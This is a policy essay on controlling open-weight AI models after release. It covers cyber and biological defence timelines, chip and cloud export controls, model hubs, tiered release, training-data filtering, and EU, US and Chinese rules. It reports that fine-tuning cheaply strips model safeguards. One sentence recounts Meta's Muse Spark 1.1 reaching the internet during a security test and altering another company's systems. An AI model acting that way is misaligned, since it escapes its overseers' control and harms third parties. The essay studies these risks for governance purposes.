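Software makers with early access, and organisations that install updates automatically, are probably close to the top row. But the 63 days cover only repairing a flaw that has already been found. At Mythos Preview's success rates, finding a new flaw and shipping the patch takes about ten weeks on average, and users take another nine to install it, for a total of 19 weeks, or a little over four months. A four-month lag is therefore slightly too short for such software, and five or six months is about enough for a typical flaw.

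Hospital equipment, factory controllers and old devices whose makers no longer publish updates belong nearer the bottom row. Even ten months won't be enough to replace most of them. Their owners can more quickly disconnect them from the internet or put other protections in front of them. The NCSC found that recent AI-assisted attackers exploited only familiar weaknesses, which is encouraging because organisations don't need a new model, or much warning, to deal with those.

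Defenders also have to repeat this preparation. A more capable closed model will find flaws that Mythos Preview missed, and an open model will eventually find them too. If closed models improve faster while the lag stays the same, defenders will have more to fix in the same number of months. AI can help write and test patches faster, but hospitals still have to schedule time to install them.

### Too short for most biological defence

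Nobody has a comparable measurement of the lag for biology, and the hacking figures are a poor substitute. Open developers might be further behind in biology than in hacking if they filter their training data, or closer than they appear if nobody has tested their models properly. Even a ten-month lag would be too short to put most of the important defences in place.

Even the fastest large vaccine effort so far took almost eleven months to produce a thoroughly tested vaccine. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first such vaccine that December. A year later, most people in low-income countries still hadn't had a dose. Developers could start work only because they knew which virus they were facing. When a closed model can help design a pathogen, defenders learn that an attack has become more likely, but not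 which pathogen to prepare for.

Defences that work against many pathogens don't have this problem. Companies that make DNA to order can check orders for DNA from dangerous organisms, and governments can monitor sewage for new diseases, stockpile good masks and improve ventilation. A single DNA company could probably tighten its checks within four months, but getting every company to do so would require laws in many countries, and improving ventilation in most public buildings would take years.

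An attacker with good instructions for making a pathogen still has to obtain materials, learn laboratory skills and get the experiments to work, which could add months or years to the warning time. Nobody knows how much of this time a capable model would save, so it would be unwise to count on the extra delay.

The acceptable failure rate is also lower for pandemics than for cyberattacks. If 86 percent of organisations repair a flaw before attackers can exploit it, most of them are safe and the rest can often recover from backups. A 14 percent chance of being unprepared for a pandemic is harder to accept, because a contagious pathogen would spread even to people whose own governments had prepared well. It is therefore better to use a lag of four to ten months to decide whether to filter the training data or withhold the weights than to rely on vaccines and ventilation being ready in time.

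## Control through chips, cloud services and model hubs

Once the lag ends and the weights are public, nobody can take them back. Governments that still want some control over how people use a large open model have to seek it through what the model needs to run. A one-gigabit internet connection can copy a compressed version of Kimi K3 in about three hours, but running it takes two dozen chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each and come from a handful of factories.

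Export controls have a much better record with physical goods than with software and data, as Sherman (2026) writes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*. In the 1990s the US government tried to keep strong encryption from leaving the country and failed, because anyone could copy the code. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, thinks published weights are more like encryption than like physical goods such as centrifuges. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, where many people depend on a few providers.

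R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, which criticizes restrictions on open models, offers a useful test for any such chokepoint: whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who has to look for it elsewhere.

### How US export law treats weights

In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which placed the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10^26 operations, under export control. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) notes that later fine-tuning counted towards the total. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the rule also covered some closed weights produced outside the United States.

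Published weights were exempt, because US export rules generally don't cover published software and technology. According to the National Law Review, an open model that someone trained further also stayed exempt unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the amount used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher. The rule also exempted any closed model trained with less computation than the most advanced open one. There is little point in restricting a model if anyone can download a better one, but this last exemption meant that a single large open release, even a foreign one, could loosen the controls on closed models.

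Few models would have needed a licence anyway. Even GPT-5 probably fell below the threshold, judging by Epoch AI's speculative estimate of its training compute.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It formally removed most of the rule, including the category for model weights, only on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

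In June, the Commerce Department used export law to make Anthropic suspend Fable 5. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a prompt from abroad. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* points out that such a model's weights stay on American servers and only access to it crosses the border. By contrast, a developer needs no licence to publish its weights for anyone in the world to download.

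The United States could end the exemption for published weights, but American developers might challenge this as a restriction on speech. Vagle considers it unclear whether weights are speech, and wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections either way (*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, 2026). Ending the exemption would also do little to restrict Moonshot and Zhipu, which can publish from China.

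### Chip exports

Fairly few companies need to cooperate to restrict chips. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. They know how many chips each direct buyer orders and where the chips are supposed to go, but not always where they end up.

A single smuggling network can supply a serious AI developer. Gomes reports that the US Department of Justice broke up a network that had used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At around $30,000 a chip, that is over 5,000 chips, and about 2,000 would be enough to train a model like Kimi K2.5 in twelve weeks.

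The US government also targets possible intermediaries. In late November 2026, BIS added seven Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, including Megaspeed of Singapore. Anyone sending a listed company goods covered by US export rules needs a licence, which BIS will presumably deny in these cases. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS cited a significant risk of diversion but did not assert that any had occurred.

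A White House official said in July that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips to build Kimi K3, but Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, according to Stan (2026), in *White House*. Moonshot either got around the chip controls or didn't need banned chips, and neither possibility suggests that the controls can keep a Chinese developer from training a model close to the frontier.

A July 2026 article in Lawfare calls the chip controls a cautionary tale because the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed during three years of restrictions. But nobody knows how Chinese developers would have done with unlimited chips. Moonshot's halt on new subscriptions in July showed that the shortage is real. It seems to limit how many customers a Chinese developer can serve more than how good a model it can train, and developers can get around the limit on customers by publishing the weights so that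 others can run the model.

### Cloud providers

A developer without enough chips can rent them. Gomes cites a 2024 study by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, which found public cloud regions with AI chips in only 30 countries, with nearly half of those regions in the United States and China. A cloud provider knows who pays for its chips, how many they use and for how long. It can therefore guess, without reading the customer's data, that a customer who rents thousands of chips for three months is training a large model.

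In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies report large training runs by foreign customers. The proposal never took effect, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule of November 19, 2026 aims to stop Chinese companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips to China (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). A chip supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

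"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with, and added up over all the chips. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which makes 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Different tasks compare with it as follows:

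| Task | H100-type chips |
|---|---|
| Fine-tune away the safeguards of a 27-billion-weight model | 1, for under two minutes |
| Run Kimi K3 | 24 |
| Retrain all of Kimi K3's weights | at least 560 |
| **Licence threshold** | **about 760** |
| Train a model like Kimi K2.5 in twelve weeks | 2,000 |
| Train a model like GPT-5 in twelve weeks | 23,000 |

The first row assumes 100 examples of 500 tokens, each used five times, at six operations per weight and token.

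The threshold therefore applies to training but is far above what is needed to run an open model or remove its safeguards. A data centre just below the limit could still train a model like Kimi K2.5 in about 32 weeks. A Chinese company can also conceal its involvement by using a firm in another country, so the supplier may not have the knowledge that triggers the licence requirement. Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, so it is too early to tell how many will comply.

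### Companies that host open models

The rule does not stop a criminal group in Europe from running Kimi K3. Unless the group has three servers of its own, it probably has to rent them or buy answers from a hosting company. A host that sells answers sees its customers' requests, so it can screen them, look for patterns and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model can.

Hosts could therefore restore some of the control lost when a developer publishes its weights. Many people use open models through hosts. According to the Lawfare article, the share of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to models, rose from less than 2 percent in late 2024 to about 61 percent of use among the top models in 2026.

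For this to work, most large hosts would have to apply similar rules, because customers can easily take the same model to another host. Some of those hosts are Chinese. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that China gives away the weights to sell the services around them, as Huawei did with telecom equipment. If American hosts became much stricter or stopped offering Chinese models, customers could move to Alibaba Cloud, where American authorities would see even less.

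Legal liability would give hosts a reason to be careful even without an agreement. *Responsibility follows control*, on the blog dri.es, compares responsibility for AI to drink-driving law. The driver is responsible, but a bar that serves someone who is visibly drunk can also lose its licence or pay damages. A host could similarly be liable if it ignored obvious signs of an attack. According to Gomes, the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive already goes some way towards this. It treats software as a product and covers open-weight models in commercial offerings, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business.

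Liability works best on companies with money and a reputation to lose. It won't influence a host that caters to criminals or someone who runs the model at home.

### Model hubs

Controlling models through hubs is easier than controlling them through thousands of hosts, because nearly everyone who downloads a well-known model gets it from one of a few websites. A hub can automatically recognise exact copies of a banned file and then remove them. It can also require users to identify themselves before they download certain models, and search model descriptions for claims that a model has no safeguards.

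But a hub can't monitor what people do with a model after they download it. If someone rounds the weights differently or fine-tunes them slightly, the file no longer matches the banned one, and checking millions of models for undisclosed derivatives would be much harder than matching files. Users can also share weights directly, without a hub. Closing even the convenient sources would require a common policy from Hugging Face and Alibaba's ModelScope, which operate under American and Chinese law respectively.

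Removing a model from Hugging Face would still put off casual users, and it would stop hosts and software makers from building on it by default. But if Kimi K3 takes three hours to copy, removing it after a day would be too late to keep it from anyone who was waiting for it. The best time for a hub to act is before it makes a model available, which would require the developer or the hub to test the model first.

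### What Washington considered in the summer of 2026

The US government had several ways to act against Chinese open models and used few of them. In June, a panel of several departments approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

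The pressure increased when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July. A White House official accused the company of large-scale distillation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, also cites an Axios source who claimed that the big AI companies, or people close to them, ask the administration for a ban on open-weight models a few times a year. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, reports that by the end of July people in Silicon Valley were openly debating a ban on Chinese open-weight models.

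Adding a developer to the Entity List makes it harder for the company to buy chips and other American technology, but Americans can still download the models it gives away, including those it published before it was listed. Zhipu was added in January 2025 and has since published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that mandatory safety reviews are ineffective unless the government also bans the models that fail. It quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that a ban would only stop legitimate American users while bad actors abroad download the weights anyway, and compares this to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. The comparison is fair in that a law can reduce harm even if some criminals ignore it. But police can take a gun out of use by seizing it, which doesn't work for a model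 when other copies exist.

Uren opposes an outright ban because American companies have good reasons to use Chinese open models. The models are cheaper, companies can run them on their own hardware, and Hugging Face's investigation of its July break-in showed that the models can help defenders. By September, the US government had decided against a ban. The measures it took in the autumn mostly concerned chips and federal purchasing.

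### Controls built into chips

Gomes would rather let developers publish weights and put controls into the chips that run them. One proposed design, FlexHEG, places a "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip. This processor checks whether the chip's work follows rules that anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could set. It could also help prove a claim such as "this model was trained with less than X operations" without revealing the weights or the data.

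He suggests starting with three rules:

- Chips keep a signed record of every training run above a certain size.
- The most capable models run only as registered copies, so that nobody can secretly duplicate them.
- Each chip regularly proves that it still follows the rules, and loses some of its abilities if it doesn't.

The last rule doesn't require a constant internet connection. A chip in a military facility, for instance, could check a licence stored on the machine, which someone renews every few months.

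The rule on registered copies is hard to reconcile with open weights. If every copy needs registration, whoever grants it decides who may run the model, and a published model becomes much more like a closed one. If only chips with the new controls enforce the rule, people can run unregistered copies on other chips. The record of training runs is more compatible with openness, but it would miss the removal of safeguards. Gomes himself cites research by Qi and colleagues showing that safeguards can be removed with ten examples and less than $0.20, and chips would have to report almost everything they ran to include jobs that small.

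These controls also require agreement from more parties than ordinary export limits do. Nvidia, AMD and Intel would have to design them, and TSMC would have to manufacture them. Chinese chip makers would have to adopt them too, because otherwise China could rely on its own chips. Gomes hopes that looser export limits for chips with the controls will persuade manufacturers. He points to an August 2025 arrangement as a sign that such bargains are possible. It let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

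Buyers may still refuse a chip that a foreign government can switch off. Governments could also use the controls to monitor ordinary businesses or punish opponents. Gomes therefore wants any shutdown to require approval from several parties, as with the codes for nuclear weapons, and wants independent auditors to see every shutdown decision.

Even if everyone agreed to chip-level controls, existing chips would keep working for years. Today's secure hardware mostly protects ordinary processors, and AI chips were on average twelve times faster than ordinary processors in tests with DeepSeek models. A meter inside a chip counts operations, so it can't distinguish vaccine design from pathogen design. Chip-level controls could therefore eventually help verify a limit on large training runs, but they are a poor tool against misuse.

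### Does restriction push use out of sight?

Gomes argues that restricting open models could make AI less safe. If people can't get them legally, he expects some to use unapproved tools and others to rely on foreign cloud companies or providers outside Western rules. Authorities would then know less about who uses AI and for what. He accepts that access limits can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, but thinks the shift to these other sources may cancel out the gain unless people also get a supervised alternative, such as subsidised access to a monitored cloud.

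He cites four developments as evidence of displacement. Smugglers moved restricted chips into illegal channels. Hugging Face had grown to more than two million public models by 2025. Tools such as Ollama and LM Studio made it easy to run compressed models on personal computers. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69 percent suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools.

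Only the smuggling clearly shows displacement, because the buyers would have had little reason to use false papers if they could have bought the chips openly. But we can't tell from it how many other buyers gave up. If the controls kept out ten chips for each one that got through, they still reduced China's supply a great deal.

The growth of Hugging Face and local tools looks ordinary. Published weights were legal throughout this period, and even the Diffusion Rule exempted them, so users weren't reacting to a restriction on open models. They had other reasons to want local models, including privacy and price. Open models' rising share of OpenRouter's traffic is also weak evidence that restrictions drove users to open models, since most of the rise probably happened before the US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026.

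The Gartner survey concerns a restriction imposed by employers. The employees used public tools, many of which are closed services whose operators can see every request, so use hidden from an employer may still have been visible to those operators. The survey also doesn't show whether a ban reduced total use of the tools.

A better test would compare daily use of open models before June 12, during Fable 5's 19-day absence and after its return. A rise that reversed in July would suggest that users had temporarily switched from Fable 5, while a steady rise throughout would suggest general growth. Hugging Face also switched to an open model, GLM-5.2, that summer, but it did so because of closed models' safeguards and was using it for a legitimate purpose.

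Gomes's prediction is plausible for people who badly want a particular capability, and criminals are more likely than hobbyists to want one that badly. A restriction might therefore reduce total use while making the most worrying users harder to see. His evidence is too weak to show which effect would be larger.

### Smaller models, lower prices and scattered training

All these controls rest on the assumption that large models need a lot of hardware in a few places. In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) warned that small, hidden and decentralised models could undermine this assumption, and much of what he described has since happened.

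Small models are the most serious problem for control through clouds and hosts. If large open models match the frontier after four to ten months, and models that fit on a consumer graphics card still match it within a year, people need a host for a given capability for only about two to eight months before they can run it at home. That period may be longer for biology, because small models can't store as many facts.

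The cost of running a model with a given level of capability is also falling quickly. Stanford's AI Index, which Gomes cites, found that the price of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, or about 19-fold a year. Hardware costs fell by only around 30 percent a year, so most of the drop must have come from other sources, such as smaller models and better software. Export controls on chips do little to slow those improvements.

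Epoch AI found that prices fell about 40-fold a year on mid-range benchmarks. If the price of the work that GLM-5.3 did to build Firefox exploits fell as fast, the cost per release would drop from $1,000 to $25 in a year. A cloud provider that watches for unusually large bills would then no longer notice this work.

The compute needed for training is falling too, though more slowly. Kembery cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the amount needed to reach a given level of language ability halves every 8.4 months, with a range of 5.3 to 13 months. At that rate, the number of chips needed to train a model like Kimi K2.5 would fall from 2,000 to 760, the number in the November rule, in about a year, or in seven to eighteen months across the full range. BIS would have to keep lowering its threshold to cover the same capability. The threshold would still help limit frontier training, where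 developers keep using more compute.

Finally, developers can spread training over several sites. Chips in one data centre normally exchange their corrections to the weights after every step, which requires very fast connections. In newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. Sending a trillion weights, at one byte each, over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 13 minutes, which is manageable if the sites only combine changes every few hours.

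A developer could then rent 500 chips at each of four sites instead of 2,000 at one. The November rule addresses this by adding up the computing power of "linked data centers", which share resources and work as a unified whole. But if the sites belong to different companies in different countries, and the customer uses a different name at each, no single provider sees more than a quarter of the project. Providers would have to share customer information to detect the whole project, and most have commercial and legal reasons not to.

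Splitting training across sites below the threshold becomes less practical as the project grows. Training a model like GPT-5 in twelve weeks would take about 30 sites just below the threshold, and the developer would have to keep their landlords from sharing information with each other.

### What chips, clouds and hubs can still cover

These controls are most useful against the risk of losing control of the very largest systems, because building one takes tens of thousands of chips, which are hard to smuggle or hide. Chip controls could also prolong a slowdown by holding back open-weight developers, though not indefinitely, since better methods keep reducing the compute they need to match an older model.

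Cloud providers and hosts can still catch misuse that takes a lot of computing, at least while the attacker needs a large model. A criminal group that runs thousands of AI agents against hospitals day and night has to buy or rent many chips, and a careful host may notice the pattern before the victims do. The host would probably miss someone who makes a few hundred dollars' worth of requests to exploit one flaw.

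It is even harder to detect someone using a model for help with a pathogen. A few long conversations could be enough, and these cost almost nothing and may look like a student's questions. Once the model can run on a laptop, no hosting company sees the conversations. The best opportunity to control this kind of misuse is before anyone publishes the weights.

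## Rules and restraint before release

A few people can stop a release until the developer uploads the model's weights. On November 3, 2026, Moonshot's managers or the Chinese government could have kept Kimi K3.1 Pro off the internet, but neither could a day later, after Moonshot had uploaded the weights.

Publishing too early is a much worse mistake than waiting too long. A developer that waits a month without good reason loses a month of sales and can still publish, but it can't take back a published model if it then learns that the model can help make a pathogen. A few weeks of testing are therefore worthwhile even if they will probably find nothing. But developers left to themselves will tend to test too little, because they bear the whole cost of waiting while most of the harm from a bad release falls on other people.

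### Releasing models in tiers

In *Beyond the Binary*, which dates from July 2025 and appeared as a paper in February 2026, the Centre for Future Generations proposes to make openness depend on the results of such tests:

| What the tests show | Who gets access | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk below the threshold | Anyone | Download, alter and share the weights |
| Risk above the threshold, but clear scientific benefit | Vetted researchers | Download the weights under security rules |
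| Risk too high for downloads, but tolerable under supervision | A wider group of researchers and developers | Use the model in a sandbox, without getting the weights |
| No safe way to release the model | Nobody outside | Nothing |

Testers would check whether a model helps someone carry out specific threats, such as making a chemical weapon or attacking a power grid. Government safety institutes would set the thresholds and test methods with specialists in each field. The Centre points to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, where a board of scientists regularly assesses new technology that could affect the Chemical Weapons Convention.

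The proposal contains no numerical thresholds, and agreeing on them will be difficult. In 2025, the US National Academies and the research organisation RAND each examined how AI might help someone make a biological weapon. Both concluded that the user would still need a lot of expertise. But RAND, which tested general-purpose models, was considerably more alarmed than the Academies, which looked mainly at specialised design tools.

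For now, each company applies its own standard. In 2025, Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4 as potentially able to help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. By that July, the open model DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks are poor evidence about weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but no common standard required DeepSeek to test it for this risk.

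The tier for vetted researchers looks like the weakest part of the scheme. If 100 research groups hold the weights and each has a 1 percent chance of leaking them each year, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 63 percent. Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and the weights were on a public file-sharing network about a week later. The Centre cites biomedical archives such as UK Biobank as precedents. These can bar a researcher who breaks the rules, but that doesn't undo a leak. A sandbox avoids the problem because the weights never leave the host's servers, although researchers then depend on the host to permit their experiments.

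### What Moonshot and Alibaba held back

Moonshot's handling of Kimi K3.1 Pro shows what a developer may do without a binding rule. The company removed cyber-related material from the model's training text and the practice environments where it learned by trial and error, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without these measures. The model's predecessor had scored 33 percent, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

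Without the measures, the new model would have scored 57.5 points higher than its predecessor. The measures removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth of the gain. That could still hinder an attack with many steps. If an attack needs five such successes in a row, the chance of completing it falls from 61 to 35 percent, though attackers can usually try again.

According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is the earlier Kimi K3 with a lot of further training. This may be one reason the effect was modest, since Moonshot could filter the training data it added, but the model probably kept whatever hacking knowledge was already in K3.

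K3.1 Pro's ordinary programming ability doesn't seem to have declined much. It scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test for programming agents, compared with 66.4 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a weak promise because Moonshot trails the closed developers and could usually keep it without filtering anything. The promise also lets Moonshot release models with more cyber capability each time a closed model improves. The same hacking ability is more dangerous in an open model than in a closed one.

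Alibaba went further and withheld the weights of its strongest model, Qwen4-Max, when it launched the model in November 2026, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. This limits misuse more than Moonshot's filtering does, but the reason may well be commercial, and a commercial decision can change with the next model. Earlier in the year, Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own API, then went back to publishing its top models with Qwen 3.8. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks business reasons best explain the Qwen 3.6 decision, because Alibaba wants customers to use its large cloud business. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, cite Chinese press reports of a dispute within the company that January, in which technical staff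 wanted to release weights in full and managers cared more about API revenue.

Zhipu would find it harder to stay closed. Its flagship model was closed in 2024, but its product director, Li Zixuan, says the company has to be open to enter the American market, where people don't accept a Chinese developer's API.

### Filtering the training data

Filtering hazardous material out of the training data is the safeguard most likely to keep working after a model is downloaded. Fine-tuning can quickly undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests, but if the model was never trained on the relevant texts, an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge.

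In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without material that could help with biological weapons. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the total compute, and the filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated tasks.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand.

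This would still not stop a well-equipped attacker. Training a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes only about nine hours on one data-centre chip. Collecting that much relevant text is harder and requires some knowledge of the subject, so filtering probably deters amateurs much better than it deters a state laboratory.

*Deep Ignorance* also found that the filtered models could use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt or through a search tool, so an attacker who already has the right papers can give them to the model. Larger models might infer some of the missing facts from ordinary biology, and experiments with small models can't rule this out. Distillation could undo the filtering too, because a model trained on an unfiltered model's answers may learn what its developer removed from the training data.

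Filtering seems better suited to biology than to hacking. Many of the most dangerous biological details appear in relatively few specialised documents, whereas hacking relies on the same understanding of software as ordinary programming. Moonshot's result is consistent with this, but the comparison isn't clean because Moonshot started from a model it had already trained.

A developer that filters out knowledge of hacking also makes its model less useful to defenders. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

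### Whether restraint could become a common standard

Suppose that ten developers could each filter their data at a cost of *c*. If any of them publishes an unfiltered model, the resulting harm eventually costs each developer *h*, through lawsuits, bans or lost trust. A developer that expects the other nine to filter should do so too if *h* is greater than *c*. But if even one of the others won't, filtering costs *c* and prevents nothing. If each of the others filters with an independent probability *q*, a developer gains from filtering only if

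h × q⁹ > c

*h* has to be at least 1.6 times *c* when *q* is 95 percent, and about 7.5 times *c* when *q* is 80 percent. So even when the costs are the same, whether a standard holds can depend on whether developers trust each other.

The cost to developers depends on what the standard requires. Removing a model's knowledge of dangerous biology is cheap, and few paying customers need that knowledge. Removing knowledge of hacking costs more, because security companies are customers who need it. A delay costs even more. If open models lose sales as quickly as *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* estimates for closed ones, a 30-day review costs the developer between 8 and 9 percent of its sales. Keeping the weights private could cost a company like Zhipu most of its foreign business. Filtering out dangerous biology is therefore the best candidate for a common standard.

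Trust is harder to establish, because outsiders can't read the training data. But they can fine-tune a published model on some dangerous text and see how quickly it learns. If it learns suspiciously fast, the developer probably didn't filter such text out of the training data properly. The test would come too late for that model, but other developers or governments could penalise the company before its next release. Governments can also raise *h* directly by making a careless release illegal.

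### Three legal systems in December 2026

The European Union, the United States and China regulate releases in quite different ways:

| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main instrument | AI Act | Executive order of June 2, 2026, and an unpublished framework | Draft export catalogue of October 16, 2026 |
| What triggers it | Over 10^25 training operations, or designation by the Commission | A classified threshold for hacking ability | Transfer abroad of a listed technology |
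| Binding | Yes | Officially no | Not yet, apart from some registration |
| Open weights | Full duties above the threshold | Apparently left out | Simplified licensing, with public technology exempt |

The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from some duties, such as writing technical documentation for the authorities, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. A model qualifies only if its licence lets anyone use, alter and share it. Kimi K3 may not qualify, because its licence sets special terms for large hosting businesses.

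The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers of these models must notify the European Commission, test for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. The Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

Some of these duties are hard to fulfil after publication. The Centre for Future Generations notes that the EU's code of practice acknowledges that developers can't easily monitor misuse of open models, and focuses on pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to downstream users. The Commission can order a developer to recall a model, but recalling published weights would remove little more than the official download.

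The threshold also misses some strong open models. Kimi K2.5 was nearly as capable as GPT-5, but Epoch AI estimates that its training used only a little over half the threshold amount of compute. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities, but only if it notices those capabilities. As training becomes more efficient, a fixed threshold will miss more models of a given ability.

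**The United States.** President Trump's June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a voluntary review of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models exceed a classified threshold for hacking ability. Developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. Its threshold covers only hacking, so a model that was dangerous only because of its biological capabilities would not meet it.

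Closed developers may find the review hard to refuse. Two weeks after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI received approval for a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the programme is "voluntary" in name only.

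Open-weight developers have so far escaped this pressure. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the White House showed companies the framework on August 4 without publishing it, and that people familiar with it told reporters it covers only closed American models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports the exemption. Xinhua's sources thought open models might face review later if their abilities jumped. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework isn't meant to restrict open models after their release. The government could still ask to review them beforehand, or use other powers afterwards, such as the supply-chain restrictions it has considered for Chinese models. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed which models the framework covers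 as unresolved.

The exemption can lead to odd results. During a security test, Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. In August, Meta was planning to publish the next version's weights. Tech Policy Press objects that publishing the weights is no reason to test a model less thoroughly. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* replies that open and closed models have different life cycles, and that treating them identically would create paperwork without protecting people equally. That is a fair point about monitoring after release, but the difference in life cycles makes testing before release more important for open models, because a problem can't be fixed in every copy later.

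**China.** Chinese policy has long favoured open weights, but scholars and officials are now discussing limits. At a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of rules. Developers would only have to register basic open-source technology. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and core technology that affects national security would stay closed or almost closed. Huang Li, another scholar cited by Cheung and Wang, wants to ban the publication of any weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Taken literally, this ban would have prevented developers from publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

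In July, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had discussed with companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. According to Cheung and Wang, officials at the commerce ministry's meetings also suggested treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

The commerce ministry's draft catalogue followed on October 16. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that it would put export controls on 23 AI technologies. These include foundation models, AI agents, chip design and large computing clusters, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malware, and would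 restrict exports of tools that use AI to find software flaws. Foreign customers could still use Chinese models through APIs, websites and apps.

Open-source exports would get simplified licensing, and technology that is already public would be exempt from the controls. The exemption is sensible because nobody can control the export of a file that anyone can download. But a model becomes public when it is first uploaded, so the controls can only restrain its release before then. If officials approve open-source exports automatically, as Brand and Lambert expect, instead of using the licensing process to examine new models, the rules will hardly restrain open-weight developers.

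Exporters have had to register certain transfers since October 16. The consultation closed on November 15, and no final text seems to have appeared by early December. In the meantime, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

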